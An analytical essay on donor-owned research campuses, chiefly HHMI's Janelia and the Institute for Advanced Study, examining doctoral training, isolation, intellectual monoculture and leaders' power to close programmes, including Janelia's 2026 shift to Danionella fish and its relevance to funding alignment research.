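# Isolation, scarce students and intellectual monoculture in standalone research campuses

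## Standalone research campuses and the three objections to them

A standalone research campus has its own staff and buildings, belongs to no university, and grants few or no degrees. Some are donor-owned, meaning that one philanthropic body pays for the site, governs it and employs the researchers. Most philanthropies instead give grants to scientists who work elsewhere. The Janelia Research Campus, near Ashburn, Virginia, is an unusually well-documented example of a donor-owned campus. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American medical research charity, opened it in 2006 to bring together biologists, physicists, chemists and computer scientists to study how circuits of neurons process information and to build better microscopes.

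In its statement for the opening, HHMI said it planned for 24 group leaders, who head Janelia's laboratories, each with a team of two to six people. HHMI pays for all the research, and the campus takes no government grants. *Looking back and looking forward at Janelia* (Rubin and O'Shea, 2019) puts the community at more than 350 scientists and its cost at just under 15% of HHMI's annual operating budget. Gerald Rubin was the founding director of the campus and Erin O'Shea was the president of HHMI. Much of what outsiders know about Janelia comes from the people who ran it.

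HHMI also funds scientists at universities, which allows a comparison of the two arrangements under a single donor. In 2004 C&EN, a chemistry news magazine, counted more than 300 of these "investigators" on 66 university campuses and gave HHMI's motto for the programme as "people, not projects". University investigators still have students to teach and a department that decides on promotion. In Harvard Magazine's *The Janelia Experiment*, Rubin said that Harvard teaches, relies largely on short government grants, promotes people on their published papers and gives tenure, while Janelia does none of this. A Janelia group leader's employer is also the only funder, and it houses the scientists who live on campus, about a third by Janelia's count. If HHMI loses interest in a Janelia scientist's work, the scientist loses the laboratory and the job, whereas a university investigator loses a source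 of money.

It isn't obvious how much university research HHMI gave up to build the place. Rubin told Harvard Magazine that the $500 million construction cost could have funded "another dozen people". Rubin and O'Shea later wrote that the alternative under discussion in 2001 was 60 more investigators, a rise from 300 to 360. The larger number looks closer to the true price. HHMI was then spending $470 million a year on its investigators, or about $1.5 million each, so Janelia's $80 million annual budget would have paid for roughly fifty of them. (The dozen may be what the construction money alone would support if HHMI had invested it and spent the income.)

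### Why the founders wanted distance

The founders' case began with a complaint that research in universities was too uniform. Rubin argued in the opening statement that most scientists can only do what peer-review committees will fund, and that those committees "tend to be very conservative". Grants come up for review every three to five years, so a sensible applicant picks a problem that will yield something by then. Rubin wanted research on the problems this system excludes. He told Physics Today, in *New Hughes Center a Biological Reflection of the Old Bell Labs* (2004), that a good proposal had about a 20% chance of success, and that he would send anyone with a 90% chance away to think of something more adventurous.

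Internal money frees researchers from the grant cycle, but it doesn't require a separate site, since HHMI could have given long-term money to groups inside universities. The argument for a separate site is that academic habits spread by contact, so people who work among colleagues competing for tenure and first authorship will start to compete for them too. Rubin and O'Shea list "geographical separation", which is meant to insulate the campus from the dominant academic culture, among the eight features they regard as central to Janelia's culture. In the same sentence they concede that isolation does harm, and they name conferences and visitor programmes as the way to reduce it.

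The historical support for this step is weaker than for the rest of the design. Rubin took his ideas from two laboratories with extraordinary records, AT&T's Bell Laboratories in New Jersey and the Medical Research Council's Laboratory of Molecular Biology (LMB) in Cambridge, England. HHMI's opening statement lists their common features: small groups, leaders who worked at the bench, a single sponsor, good support services, and evaluation by their own people instead of outside experts. Harvard Magazine's list adds limited tenure and a collegial culture. Neither list includes distance from universities, and the LMB is in a university city. Rubin also studied only successes, so his examples don't show how many unsuccessful laboratories had small groups and a single sponsor too.

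Rubin (2006), in *Janelia Farm*, called the campus an experiment in "the social engineering of research communities". That is somewhat at odds with a quotation on Janelia's *Thoughts on Scientific Culture*, a page of quotations from admired scientists, in which Max Perutz of the LMB insists that creativity in science "cannot be organized". The founders proposed to judge the result by a "deletion test": after twenty years, would science look substantially different without Janelia's contributions? Rubin and O'Shea, assessing their own work after twelve years, were confident that it would.

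### Who objects

Named critics of Janelia's site are hard to find. Physics Today and C&EN covered the plans in 2004, Harvard Magazine covered the new campus, and Weir's *Janelia Farm staffing up* covered the opening for The Scientist. None of them quoted anyone who thought the location or the lack of students was a mistake. BioSpace's *Biotech Magnet*, published before the opening, even presented Janelia as a way to reduce isolation, because it would bring together 300 scientists who would otherwise work "isolated in university laboratories". The objections about students and distance therefore rest largely on inference and on what the founders themselves conceded. The objection about leadership does have named critics, most of them recent.

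The three objections to standalone research campuses are worth stating carefully, because each starts from a premise about how campuses work that is often plainly true, then makes a claim about the resulting harm that might not be true.

### Few students weaken the talent pipeline

The talent pipeline is the steady arrival of new researchers through teaching, doctoral training and hiring. No one disputes that Janelia adds little to doctoral training. It grants no degrees, and PhD students, who take their degrees from partner universities, made up about a tenth of the people in its laboratories in 2019. The founders intended something like this. Rubin told Physics Today that many researchers eventually want to teach or go into administration, and he wished them well in doing so elsewhere. In HHMI's *Putting Janelia on the Map* (2011), he said the right measure of success at five years was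 whether the right scientists had come.

Weir reported that Janelia chose its first seven group leaders from more than 300 candidates. But universities had trained those candidates, as well as the postdoctoral researchers who filled half the places in Janelia's laboratories by 2019. A field made up mostly of such campuses could not rely on other institutions to train its researchers, as a single campus can. Any harm should therefore depend on how large the campus is relative to its field.

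Janelia could reduce the supply of new scientists by drawing teachers away from universities. Several of its early recruits gave up tenured posts. If their universities left the posts empty, or filled them with people in other fields, the number of new doctorates in neuroscience or imaging would fall some years later, and laboratories, including Janelia's, would find it harder to hire. If the objection is right, few former Janelia scientists should go on to lead university laboratories with students of their own. If universities refill the posts and Janelia's scientists return to teaching, the objection fails even though the campus itself trains almost nobody. Rubin and O'Shea expect nearly all their scientists to end up elsewhere, which would make Janelia a late stage in scientists' training rather than a drain on the supply.

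No critic in the coverage makes this argument against Janelia. Rubin comes closest, since he told Harvard Magazine that his model would not suit Harvard, partly because of the university's teaching mission.

### Distance and close quarters produce monoculture

In an intellectual monoculture, most researchers in a field or institute share the same questions, methods and assumptions. A standalone campus can encourage this in two ways, which can operate separately. Scientists who work far from other institutions are less likely to meet someone who thinks their whole approach is wrong. It is also awkward to tell a colleague so when that colleague is a neighbour and collaborator. Psychologists call the suppression of doubt inside a close group groupthink.

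Hiring could also contribute to intellectual monoculture. Rubin and O'Shea advise recruiting only people who actively prefer Janelia's way of working, because Janelia could rarely change anyone's style after they arrived. But this selects for temperament, and two scientists who both like small laboratories and bench work can still disagree about how the brain computes.

Evidence of intellectual monoculture at Janelia would be convergence in methods and assumptions among people who started out with different ones. If this were happening, Janelia's groups would increasingly cite one another, adopt outside techniques late, and miss mistakes that a sceptical colleague should have caught, leaving outsiders to find them. Shared questions would not be evidence, because HHMI deliberately picked a small number of problems and hired people to work on them. The fair comparison is with an equal number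 of scientists working on the same problem at scattered universities, since any group that concentrates on one problem will look narrow next to biology as a whole.

If the founders' remedy works, none of this should appear. The remedy is substantial. Virginia Living, a regional magazine, counted about 15 conferences a year at Janelia, and in 2011 HHMI reported 100 visiting scientists there from 15 countries. The campus is also not very remote, since Janelia advertises an international airport eight miles away.

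The founders' account of what went wrong fits neither side's argument well. Rubin and O'Shea describe a "slow, steady drift toward a more conventional environment" whenever management did not push back. People concentrated on continuing successful programmes and documenting their individual achievements, and took fewer risks. This partly fits the objection that a settled group will carry on with what it knows. But the habits were those of academia, which suggests that being thirty miles away in Virginia had not isolated the campus from academic culture. Group leaders knew that they would one day be looking for jobs at universities, which Rubin and O'Shea give as a reason people hold back from collaborative work.

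A campus whose researchers think alike can still make its field more varied, if their shared views differ from those common elsewhere in the field. When Janelia's founders complained about peer review, they were in effect arguing that universities were the monoculture and Janelia the exception. That defence holds for one unusual institute among many ordinary ones, but it weakens as the institute's share of the field grows.

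### One leadership's taste decides what people study, and for how long

An agenda-setter is a person or body that decides which research questions a group of people will pursue or a sum of money will fund. When HHMI funds 300 investigators as "people, not projects", it lets them set most of the agenda. At Janelia, HHMI sets more of the agenda itself. It consulted outside experts in a series of workshops, and in 2004 Rubin announced two research areas for the entire campus. According to Janelia, the director sets policy and direction with help from an advisory committee that the director chairs. Group leaders choose their own experiments within the areas chosen for them, and the campus judges their work internally.

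Rubin and O'Shea seem to have been aware of the difficulty. "We do not claim unusual ability to recognize areas worthy of pursuit," they wrote, and announced open competitions for new areas and a fixed 15-year term for each. Both measures would somewhat limit the leadership's discretion.

If leaders' taste decides the research areas regardless, the areas should resemble the leaders' own specialities and change when a leader leaves or has a new idea, and published terms should give way when the leadership wants something else. If it doesn't, areas should outlast directors and close on schedule, or close early for reasons that outside scientists would accept. Some leaders say openly that they choose what they know. Astera, another philanthropic body that runs its own research, says in its *Program Update* that it chose its two fields partly because its leaders "personally know them well", and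 argues that this lets them tolerate more uncertainty. That could well be right, since a leader who understands the technical details can back a strange idea that a committee would turn down. But such a leader can also overrate an idea because it is familiar.

*Janelia sunsets rodent work, launches transparent fish project* (McMurray, 2026) reported that Janelia would close two programmes well before their 15 years were up. Nick Steinmetz, a neuroscientist at the University of Washington, called the replacement a "niche topic of uncertain value". He was objecting to the choice of project, a criticism that could equally be made of a grant programme. Two Janelia scientists who have to leave made a complaint specific to donor ownership. One of them said HHMI "can just change their mind at any moment."

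Both asked McMurray for anonymity because they feared retaliation. HHMI employs everyone at Janelia and funds hundreds of prominent biologists outside it, so the people best placed to criticise the campus have often had a reason not to. The earlier shortage of named critics is therefore weak evidence that there was little to criticise.

### Why the question arises for alignment research

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. A donor who wants more of it can pay for more people in existing groups or build a site and employ them there, the same choice HHMI had in 2001. The arguments for building apply here with little change. Some problems may need engineers and theorists in one place for longer than a grant lasts, which a campus could provide.

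An alignment campus would be part of a much smaller field than Janelia was. Neuroscience and microscopy existed long before Janelia, and thousands of laboratories with other funders worked on them. If Rubin backed the wrong problem, most neuroscientists carried on with their own. Alignment research is younger and much smaller, and a few funders and companies already set much of its agenda, so a campus of several hundred people might employ enough of the field for its assumptions to spread to everyone else. If it recruited those people from existing groups, which is called displacement, the field could lose supervisors and independent teams without gaining many researchers.

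A mistake might take a long time to show. Twelve years after Janelia opened, Rubin and O'Shea thought the importance of its tools would take another decade to become clear.

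## The case of Janelia: its site, its students and its change of direction in 2026

Janelia turned twenty in October 2026, the age at which its founders had proposed to judge it. Its record helps much more in assessing some of the objections than others. There are usable counts of students but very little evidence about whether the site deterred anyone. One decision, announced by HHMI in June 2026, bears directly on the power of a few leaders.

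### The site, and who would move there

Janelia is on the Potomac, 55 kilometres upstream from Washington. According to Rubin and O'Shea, it had 195 homes for staff in 2019, in apartment buildings, studios and townhouses, and more than a quarter of the people who worked there lived in them. HHMI has since added 100 apartments.

Rubin also wanted the main building to make colleagues run into each other. He told Harvard Magazine that he kept groups to six because people have meaningful interactions with only about 20 others, so if every group had 20 members, nobody would talk to the group next door. The building has a cafeteria, a pub and a good deal of interior glass. If the design works, it brings researchers into even closer contact, which should worry anyone who expects monoculture.

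HHMI did spend money on bringing in visitors to counter the campus's isolation. Janelia has a 96-room guest house, mostly for conference participants and other short-term visitors. Weir reported in 2006 that the campus would have laboratory space for 100 visiting scientists in rotation, and by 2011 HHMI was reporting 100 visiting scientists. In October 2026, Janelia Research Campus' *You + Janelia* still invited outsiders to attend conferences and apply as visiting scientists.

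By 2019 Janelia had also sent more than 5,600 samples of its fluorescent dyes to over 900 laboratories, and a public stock centre had distributed its genetically modified fruit flies to 1,500. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that its scientists are isolated, but it is only weak evidence on intellectual monoculture, which concerns whether they receive outside criticism. People who use a tool will report its faults, but they have no particular reason to comment on the theory of the brain that its makers are testing with it.

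There is less evidence on hiring. No account of Janelia's recruitment gives the number of people who turned down a post because of its location. Janelia could clearly fill its jobs. Weir found that at the opening it had filled 11 of 24 group leader posts and 7 of 20 junior posts, with fierce competition for the rest. Rubin and O'Shea say they expected the campus to appeal to only a small subset of scientists, and were pleasantly surprised by how strongly it appealed to them. But people who would never live near Ashburn don't apply, so the site may still have put off many scientists, for example those whose partners also needed academic jobs.

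Janelia Research Campus' *Joint Graduate Program Alumni* lists everyone who has earned a doctorate for work on the campus, along with their supervisors. Of the 25 supervisors, 16 no longer appear among the laboratories that Janelia lists. That is a lot of turnover, but Janelia appoints people for fixed terms and expects nearly all of them to leave. Some may have left because they disliked the location, but we can't separate that from the effect of the contracts using Janelia alone, because everyone there has worked at the same site on a fixed term.

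### Doctoral students, 2006 to 2026

Weir reported in 2006 that Janelia's graduate students would train through a partnership with the University of Chicago and the University of Cambridge. Johns Hopkins University joined later. By 2019, according to Rubin and O'Shea, 190 people worked in Janelia's 41 laboratories. Half were postdoctoral researchers, 40% were scientific staff and 10% were PhD students, which is about 19 students, or fewer than one for every two laboratories. The three universities had granted a total of 23 doctorates for research at Janelia in twelve years, just under two a year.

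The numbers have since fallen. In July 2026 the alumni list had 28 people on it. Twelve had graduated in 2017 or 2018 and four since the start of 2020, and none had a graduation date later than 2023. Janelia Research Campus' *Meet Our Graduate Scholars* listed eight current students in five laboratories in February 2025.

| | Plan in 2006 | 2019 | Latest figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner universities | Chicago, Cambridge | Chicago, Cambridge, Johns Hopkins | Johns Hopkins |
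| Laboratories | 44, including 20 small ones for junior fellows | 41 | 47 (October 2026) |
| PhD students | no published target | about 19 | 8 (February 2025) |
| Students per laboratory | – | about 0.5 | about 0.2 |
| Doctorates so far | – | 23 | 28 (July 2026) |

The latest figures are probably a little too low. Two of the eight students started in 2018 and 2019 and may well have graduated by now without being added to the list of alumni. The list of current students may also omit those on a newer Johns Hopkins programme. Even so, the error would have to be large for the true numbers to match those of 2019.

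Chicago's most recent doctorate on the list dates from 2019 and Cambridge's from 2021. Janelia Research Campus' *Joint Graduate Programs* now lists a neuroscience doctorate and a cross-disciplinary one in biomedical science (XDBio), both awarded by Johns Hopkins. Janelia describes the neuroscience programme as "intentionally small". Students spend their first year in Baltimore, taking courses and trying out laboratories, then move to Janelia for the rest of the degree. They have one mentor in each place. They can name the Janelia group leaders they want to work with when they apply to Johns Hopkins, or arrange a place after they arrive.

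This arrangement makes Janelia dependent on another institution's admissions. The neuroscience programme admitted 13 of 768 applicants in 2024, according to Johns Hopkins School of Medicine's *Admissions Information for the PhD in Neuroscience*. The school reported 8 admissions for 2025 and, in its *Admissions Information for the PhD in Neuroscience Training Program (NTP)*, 6 from 724 applicants for 2026. Most of the programme's students work in Baltimore. If the programme keeps admitting six students a year and one or two of them go to Janelia, the campus will receive about as many each year as it has on average since it opened.

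The whole neuroscience programme had 118 students in August 2026, and students take an average of 5.9 years to finish. With steady intake, that would be about 20 doctorates a year. Janelia produced six in each of its best years and has averaged about 1.4 a year over two decades.

So the premise of the talent-pipeline objection is true, and more so than in 2019. But Janelia has a fairly good reply to the charge that this leaves anyone worse off. Rubin and O'Shea point out that biomedical science already trains far more people than it has faculty posts to fill. Janelia gives much of the work that students do elsewhere to career staff scientists, whose posts are long-term but neither permanent nor tenured. Of its researchers who earn six-figure salaries, three-quarters are not group leaders. In a field with too many trainees, a campus that adds few more and employs some of the surplus does little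 harm. The same policy would be harmful in a field short of trained people.

Janelia also sends many more postdoctoral researchers than students to other institutions. It employed about 95 postdocs in 2019 and limits their appointments to five years in total. If their number stays steady, at least 19 must leave each year, roughly ten times the number of doctorates. The institutions that hire them get researchers with several more years of experience than new doctoral graduates.

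Group leaders matter most for the pipeline, because one who takes a university post can train students for decades. HHMI helps with this move. Under the 2019 terms, a group leader who has completed ten years can compete for a "transfer ticket", which is continued HHMI support as an investigator at another institution. Someone who fails the final review gets two years of transitional money, about $1.5 million. Counting how many of the 16 departed supervisors now have doctoral students would test the objection better than counting the students at Janelia.

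### The fifteen-year policy

According to Janelia Research Campus' *About Us*, the campus moved in 2017 to a model in which each research area lasts about 15 years. Rubin and O'Shea explained in 2019 that they hoped scheduled turnover would counteract the drift towards conventional work. Members of a permanent programme have every incentive to continue with what already works. An end date should create some urgency and bring in newcomers who need each other to succeed.

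Rubin and O'Shea also argued for a fixed term because they wanted an end date that didn't depend on anyone's judgement. Janelia might develop an area until universities could continue it with funding from elsewhere, or it might fail to break through, in which case it should concede defeat. They wrote that it was impossible to predict how long either would take, "or even to recognize in real time" when Janelia's involvement had stopped being worth it. They cited the progress of the original areas over 12 years in support of a 15-year term.

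Under the plan, Janelia would run three research areas at once and replace one every five years, and the number of group leaders would rise from roughly 45 to 60. Mechanistic Cognitive Neuroscience, the study of how the brain enables cognition, began in 2019. HHMI formed it from Janelia's existing neurobiology groups without a competition. The next area was to be chosen through an open international competition in 2019 and 2020, and in 2022 Janelia launched 4D Cellular Physiology, the study of how cells in organs and tissues communicate and work together. HHMI expected to choose a third area by competition in 2024 or 2025.

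No third area had opened by June 2026, when *Janelia Research Campus*, a Johns Hopkins School of Medicine guide for prospective students, described only these two. Janelia had 47 laboratories that autumn instead of 60, and three of those belonged to O'Shea, Rubin and Nelson Spruston, the current director. The missing laboratories were to work in the third area, so its failure to open is a simpler explanation for their absence than the site is.

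Janelia Research Campus describes a plan to develop each research area "for roughly 15 years", but HHMI never promised any individual that long. Group leaders had shorter appointments. In May 2026 Janelia was advertising posts of up to ten years, with a review after five. A young scientist deciding whether to move to Virginia would still reasonably have read the two together and concluded that, if the area would last until the 2030s, the main risk to the job was their own performance at the review.

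### What HHMI announced in June 2026

In mid-June HHMI announced that Janelia would try to record the activity of the entire brain of a vertebrate, a tiny fish called Danionella. It has transparent skin and no top to its skull, and it stays transparent as an adult, while zebrafish, the usual choice, are transparent only as larvae. According to Texas Public Radio's *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?*, Janelia scientists have already monitored many neurons at once in larval zebrafish, which have about 80,000. An adult Danionella has about 650,000. Experimenters often have to hold the fish still, but Janelia wants to record from fish that swim freely. It also plans to map every connection in the brain and build an AI system that helps scientists interpret the data and design the next experiment.

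Biologists recognised this species of Danionella as separate only in 2021, but Janelia plans to triple its space for fish, and its leaders expect the number of scientists working on Danionella to grow from about 10 to 100 or more. O'Shea said she would be "ecstatic" to understand a single complex behaviour, such as schooling, in ten years. In *Why a brain research lab is switching from fruit flies to tiny fish* (Hamilton, 2026), Rubin called the change "a big, risky bet" and said this was what made it interesting.

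Neither of these broadcasts mentioned that anyone would lose a laboratory. That came out on 22 June, when McMurray reported that Janelia would close both Mechanistic Cognitive Neuroscience and 4D Cellular Physiology, seven and four years into their 15-year terms, to make room for work on the fish. Janelia would also phase out projects that use rodents, so six to eight laboratories have to wind down over roughly three years, each with an extra $1 million to help it move. Other groups could stay if they changed their work to fit the new projects. Fruit flies and larval zebrafish will serve as test beds for the technology, but Spruston said it was too early to know whether Janelia would eventually phase them out too.

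Two of the scientists who must leave told McMurray that they felt betrayed. A group leader in the cognitive neuroscience programme said that "all promises of long-term stability have been broken". The group leader also complained that four or five years is enough to set up a difficult experiment, but not to turn it into papers that a university hiring committee will recognise. It isn't clear whether those years include the three that remain. Janelia had told its scientists not to worry about publishing frequently, and some of them now have to compete with people who tried to do so.

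Rubin's own timetable supports the complaint. In 2006 he told Weir that at Janelia it might take five years to know whether a project was going in the right direction, and ten to know whether it had accomplished something. The cell physiology programme was a year short of the five-year mark.

The departing scientists also lack a history of winning grants. HHMI's *Grants Fellowships and Awards* forbids researchers at Janelia to accept fellowships from government agencies, including the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. Janelia used to advertise freedom from grant applications as one of its main attractions. It still is one for scientists who stay, but it leaves a gap in the CV of anyone who has to find a university job in 2029.

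At least three of the eight doctoral students on the 2025 list were studying mice or rats. A neuroscience doctorate at Johns Hopkins takes nearly six years on average, and Janelia's rodent laboratories now have about three years left. Students who are well advanced can probably finish, but a new student who joined one of these laboratories today would have to expect to move.

### The defence, and what outsiders thought

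Rubin called the change a "major course correction". He told McMurray that both programmes had first-rate scientists, but that their work would happen even if Janelia weren't doing it. HHMI already funds hundreds of good biologists at universities, so in his view a campus doing the same kind of science would have no purpose. He has held this view from the beginning. Soon after the opening, he told Harvard Magazine that his "nightmare failure scenario" was someone saying in 20 years that HHMI had built another Whitehead or Salk, two excellent independent institutes where HHMI already funds scientists. Twenty years later, he seems to have concluded that this was starting to happen.

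Spruston's defence was mainly about how HHMI was treating people. He acknowledged that the change created difficulties for those outside the new programme, and said Janelia was giving them "a long runway" and money so that they would land on their feet. By the standards of academic science this is generous. A university laboratory that loses its main grant may have months, not years. For comparison, the 2019 terms offered about $1.5 million to a group leader who failed the ten-year review. (The $1 million is additional money, so it may come on top of existing entitlements.)

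Neuroscientists elsewhere disagreed about the project. Philippe Mourrain of Stanford University said the move made sense because mice are over-represented in neuroscience. Kenneth Miller of Columbia University thought, based on Janelia's description, that it had picked the right animal for studying how a nervous system produces behaviour. Matthew Lovett-Barron of the University of California, San Diego, was excited. Nick Steinmetz, one of the few people to criticise the project under their own name, had doubts about the fish and objected to spending so much on the project while neuroscientists were struggling for funding.

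I don't think these reactions settle much. Mourrain and Lovett-Barron work on Danionella and will benefit from any tools Janelia builds. Miller hadn't heard of the fish before the announcement. They all commented on whether the project was promising, and someone can think it is very promising without thinking HHMI should have closed two other programmes to pay for it.

Mourrain's remark bears on monoculture. Janelia is becoming narrower, because 100 or more of its scientists will study one species and groups that wanted to stay had to bring their work into line. Neuroscience as a whole may become slightly more varied, because a few mouse laboratories will give way to many people studying a fish that almost nobody else studies. Management chose the subject, and the people who didn't fit are leaving. This differs from groupthink because nobody had to suppress a doubt, but the effect on criticism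 could still be similar, since the scientists with the strongest reasons to doubt the choice of the fish will have left.

### Who made the choice

McMurray's report mentions no open competition for the Danionella project and names no outside scientist HHMI consulted. Lovett-Barron, who runs one of the few laboratories that already specialised in the fish, said the announcement came as a surprise. This suggests that HHMI didn't consult many of the specialists, though it may have consulted some, and they would probably have heard about an open competition.

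The idea for the new direction probably came from inside the organisation. Before the announcement, Janelia had a laboratory using Danionella to study social decisions and a project on the cognition of adult Danionella. HHMI had also launched a programme, centred at Janelia, to put AI into every stage of research, and already called the approach "AI-in-the-Loop". HHMI's leaders made these two lines of work, which they were already funding, the focus of the campus.

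The project only partly matches its leaders' own specialities. Rubin is a fly biologist who played a key role in mapping the fruit fly's brain. He has backed a fish project at the expense of programmes that included one he helped to create, so loyalty to the fly can't explain the decision. But the project requires a complete map of the connections in a small brain, new imaging technology and large teams to run it, which is close to what Janelia did with the fly.

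Changes of director don't fully explain it either. Rubin stepped down as director in 2020, and Ronald Vale held the post until Spruston took over in 2024. The cell physiology programme opened under Vale and is closing under his successor, which is roughly what one would expect if programmes depended on the directors who backed them. But cognitive neuroscience began under Rubin, who, as head of biology, publicly defended its closure. He remained influential long after his term as director ended. O'Shea, who made the case for the 15-year policy with him in 2019, is still president of HHMI and spoke for the new project.

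### Dependence on a few leaders, or a useful power

The episode seems to me to show both. It's difficult to imagine a university moving 100 scientists to a barely studied fish, because tenured professors would refuse and each laboratory would need its own grant from a committee that wanted evidence the method worked. If whole-brain recording in Danionella needs optical engineers, thousands of fish tanks and a decade, somebody has to be able to commit all of these together. HHMI could do so because it employs the scientists and owns the building. A donor who made grants could have offered money for work on the fish, but would have had to wait for people to apply.

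That is a good argument for the power to start programmes, but a much weaker one for the power to stop them early. The 2019 plan had room for a third research area and 15 more group leaders, and HHMI was due to choose the area at about this time. It could have chosen Danionella and let the other areas run until 2034 and 2037. The full project may have needed more money or space than that would have left. But then the reason for closing the programmes would be limited resources, whereas Rubin publicly argued that the work could happen elsewhere.

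Whether the work passes his test depends on conditions outside Janelia. Rodent neuroscience is a large field, and a few years ago a good rodent laboratory could have expected to find a place at a university. If funding is now as bad as Steinmetz says, and university programmes are shrinking as the one at Johns Hopkins appears to be, some of this work will stop, which would mean it passed the test after all. The best evidence will be whether the six to eight laboratories are still doing the same research in 2030.

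More basically, closing the programmes early conflicts with Rubin and O'Shea's 2019 argument for a fixed term, which was that nobody could recognise in real time when an area had stopped needing Janelia. In 2026, HHMI's leaders decided that two areas had reached that point. They may have been right, since they had much more information than in 2019. But a fixed term can only protect an institution from its leaders' judgement if they can't set the term aside, and nothing prevented HHMI's leaders from doing so. The financial penalty was also small. Transition money for eight laboratories comes to $8 million, and Janelia has put its annual operating budget at $130 million.

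It is unclear how much of this is due to donor ownership in general. The same person has dominated Janelia since he began planning it in 2000, so an outsider can't separate the effect of having a single funder from the effect of having a founder who never left. Universities close departments and companies close laboratories, sometimes with much less notice, and we can't work out from one campus whether donor-owned institutes do this more often. The success or failure of the work with the fish won't show whether this was a good way to decide, because a project can fail after a careful decision or succeed after an arbitrary one. The two scientists who spoke to McMurray may represent most of their colleagues or only themselves, and their fear of retaliation makes this hard to find out.

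The effect on future recruits may matter more than the loss of the rodent laboratories. Anyone who joins Janelia in 2027 will know that a 15-year programme can end after four years. It would be sensible for them to publish early and keep up work that a university would hire them for, even if a slower project would be better science. The 15-year policy was supposed to prevent this conventional behaviour.

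## How other institutes outside universities handled students and distance

Janelia's record can't show how its scientists would have done in a city or with more students. Other institutes made different choices about location and students, and several later changed them. The best-known argument about such places is about the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, New Jersey, which has never enrolled a student.

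### Two complaints about the Institute for Advanced Study

Abraham Flexner, an educational reformer, founded the Institute for Advanced Study in 1930 with money from a department-store family. He modelled it on the Rockefeller Institute in New York, which his brother Simon ran, and he didn't want a graduate school. Its professors have no classes to teach and choose their own subjects.

The physicist Richard Feynman pitied some of the professors he saw at the Institute for Advanced Study while he was at Princeton in the 1940s. In *The Dignified Professor* (Feynman and Leighton, 1985), he explains why he would never accept a post without teaching. His main reason is morale. He argues that every researcher goes through long periods without an idea, and that a teacher can at least feel useful in the meantime, whereas someone with no other duties starts to feel guilty and still has no ideas. Teaching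 also supplies some ideas, because going back over elementary material occasionally suggests something new, and students ask questions that lead back to deep problems the lecturer had given up on. Feynman adds that the Institute's theorists had no contact with experimenters.

He admits that teaching is "the greatest pain in the neck in the world" while the ideas are flowing. So it does a little harm in good periods and helps in bad ones. That help should matter more at a place like Janelia, where Rubin wanted risky projects, because most people there will have long unsuccessful stretches. The point about experimenters doesn't apply to Janelia, which is full of them.

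Feynman's evidence is thin, though. He names nobody at the Institute who ran out of ideas, and his own experience at Cornell University after the war is mixed. While teaching there, he couldn't do any research, which he later blamed partly on the work of preparing lectures. He says he recovered after the head of his laboratory told him to stop worrying about what Cornell expected. He then saw someone throw a plate in the cafeteria and, for fun, worked out how it wobbled, which led him back to the work that won him a Nobel Prize. Both the reassurance and the chance observation could have happened at an institute without students. Teaching did give him a job he enjoyed while he believed he was burned out, which supports the point about morale.

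Feynman's argument also supports teaching classes, which is different from having doctoral students. A student who spends five years on one experiment in a supervisor's laboratory may never ask the supervisor an elementary question about physics. So an institute could add a graduate school and get very little of what Feynman valued.

The other, harsher complaint comes from Richard Hamming, a mathematician who spent most of his career at Bell Laboratories. In his 1986 talk *You and Your Research*, he said that the Institute "has ruined more good scientists than any institution has created". Judging by what they did, he said, they were superb before they arrived and only good afterwards.

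This comparison is flawed because the Institute appoints people for having just done something superb, and most people who do one superb thing don't do another, wherever they work. Time's *The Eternal Apprentice*, a 1948 profile of the Institute's director, reported that physicists sadly considered Albert Einstein "a landmark, not a beacon", but he had joined the Institute at 54, almost twenty years after finishing general relativity. To support Hamming's claim, one would need to show that equally brilliant scientists who stayed in universities kept doing superb work.

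Hamming also doesn't blame isolation or the lack of students. He makes the remark while arguing that famous scientists will no longer work on the small problems that big results grow out of. His main example is Claude Shannon, who founded information theory at Bell Laboratories and then, according to Hamming, didn't know how to follow that work. Shannon moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had plenty of students. He had also spent a year at the Institute for Advanced Study before his most famous research.

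Some statistical evidence supports the idea that fame is the cause. *Prizes and Productivity* (Borjas and Doran, 2013) compared winners of the Fields Medal, the top prize in mathematics, with contenders who had won other major prizes but not the Fields. The medal is awarded only every four years and only to people under about 40, so luck partly determines who gets it. The two groups published at similar rates until the award. Afterwards the medalists published fewer papers, received fewer citations and mentored fewer students than the contenders. Since the contenders were about as good, the tendency of exceptional people to return to normal can't easily explain the gap.

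Borjas and Doran attribute about half of the fall to medalists trying unfamiliar subjects, often outside pure mathematics. This looks more like Feynman's work on the wobbling plate than Hamming's account of scientists who refuse to work on anything small. It might even be good for mathematics, since a paper count is a poor measure of the value of what the medalists found in their new fields. Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the medal in 2002 and became a professor at the Institute, turned to the foundations of mathematics and using computers to check proofs. In 2012–13 he and two colleagues led a special year at the Institute, where visitors and professors wrote a 600-page book on the subject in under six months.

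### What the defenders say

In Web of Stories' *Why I don't like the PhD system*, recorded in 1998, the physicist Freeman Dyson gave nearly the opposite account from Feynman's. Dyson had taken over Feynman's place at Cornell, and left for the Institute in 1953. He objected to doctoral training because a student had to stay with one problem for two or three years, while he lost interest in most problems within a year. At the Institute he could work with a postdoctoral researcher for six months or a year, and then both were free to do something else.

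Dyson acknowledged other motives for choosing the Institute. It offered him $12,500 a year when Cornell was paying $8,000, he had three children, and the title carried some prestige. He also said that Cornell was a real community and that he still felt more at home there. His account is therefore good evidence that some productive people do better without students, but not that the Institute was a livelier place. Feynman and Dyson may both have been right about themselves, in which case it makes sense to have both kinds of post. The Institute apparently agreed. According to Feynman and Leighton, it offered Feynman a professorship split equally with Princeton University because he liked teaching and experiments. He laughed at the offer because it was so far beyond what he thought he could live up to.

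Visitors to the Institute for Advanced Study were enthusiastic. Perry Miller, a Harvard professor of American literature who was there for a year, called the freedom "Paradise" in The Harvard Crimson's *Institute for Advanced Study Frees Scholar* (1953). But Miller was taking only a year's break from teaching and had Harvard to go back to, while Feynman was worried about people who had nothing else to do for the rest of their careers.

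Visitors are also the Institute's main protection against isolation. Institute for Advanced Study's *Frequently Asked Questions* counts about 200 a year, nearly seven for every permanent professor. They come from universities and return to them. The Institute's location, about a mile from the centre of Princeton, also helps. When the Institute opened in 1933, Princeton Alumni Weekly reported that it was borrowing space in the university's mathematics building, where its staff would mix with the mathematicians there. It moved to its own building in 1939, shortly before Feynman saw it. It still depended on the university for books, and The Harvard Crimson reported that it had given Princeton's library half a million dollars in return for access.

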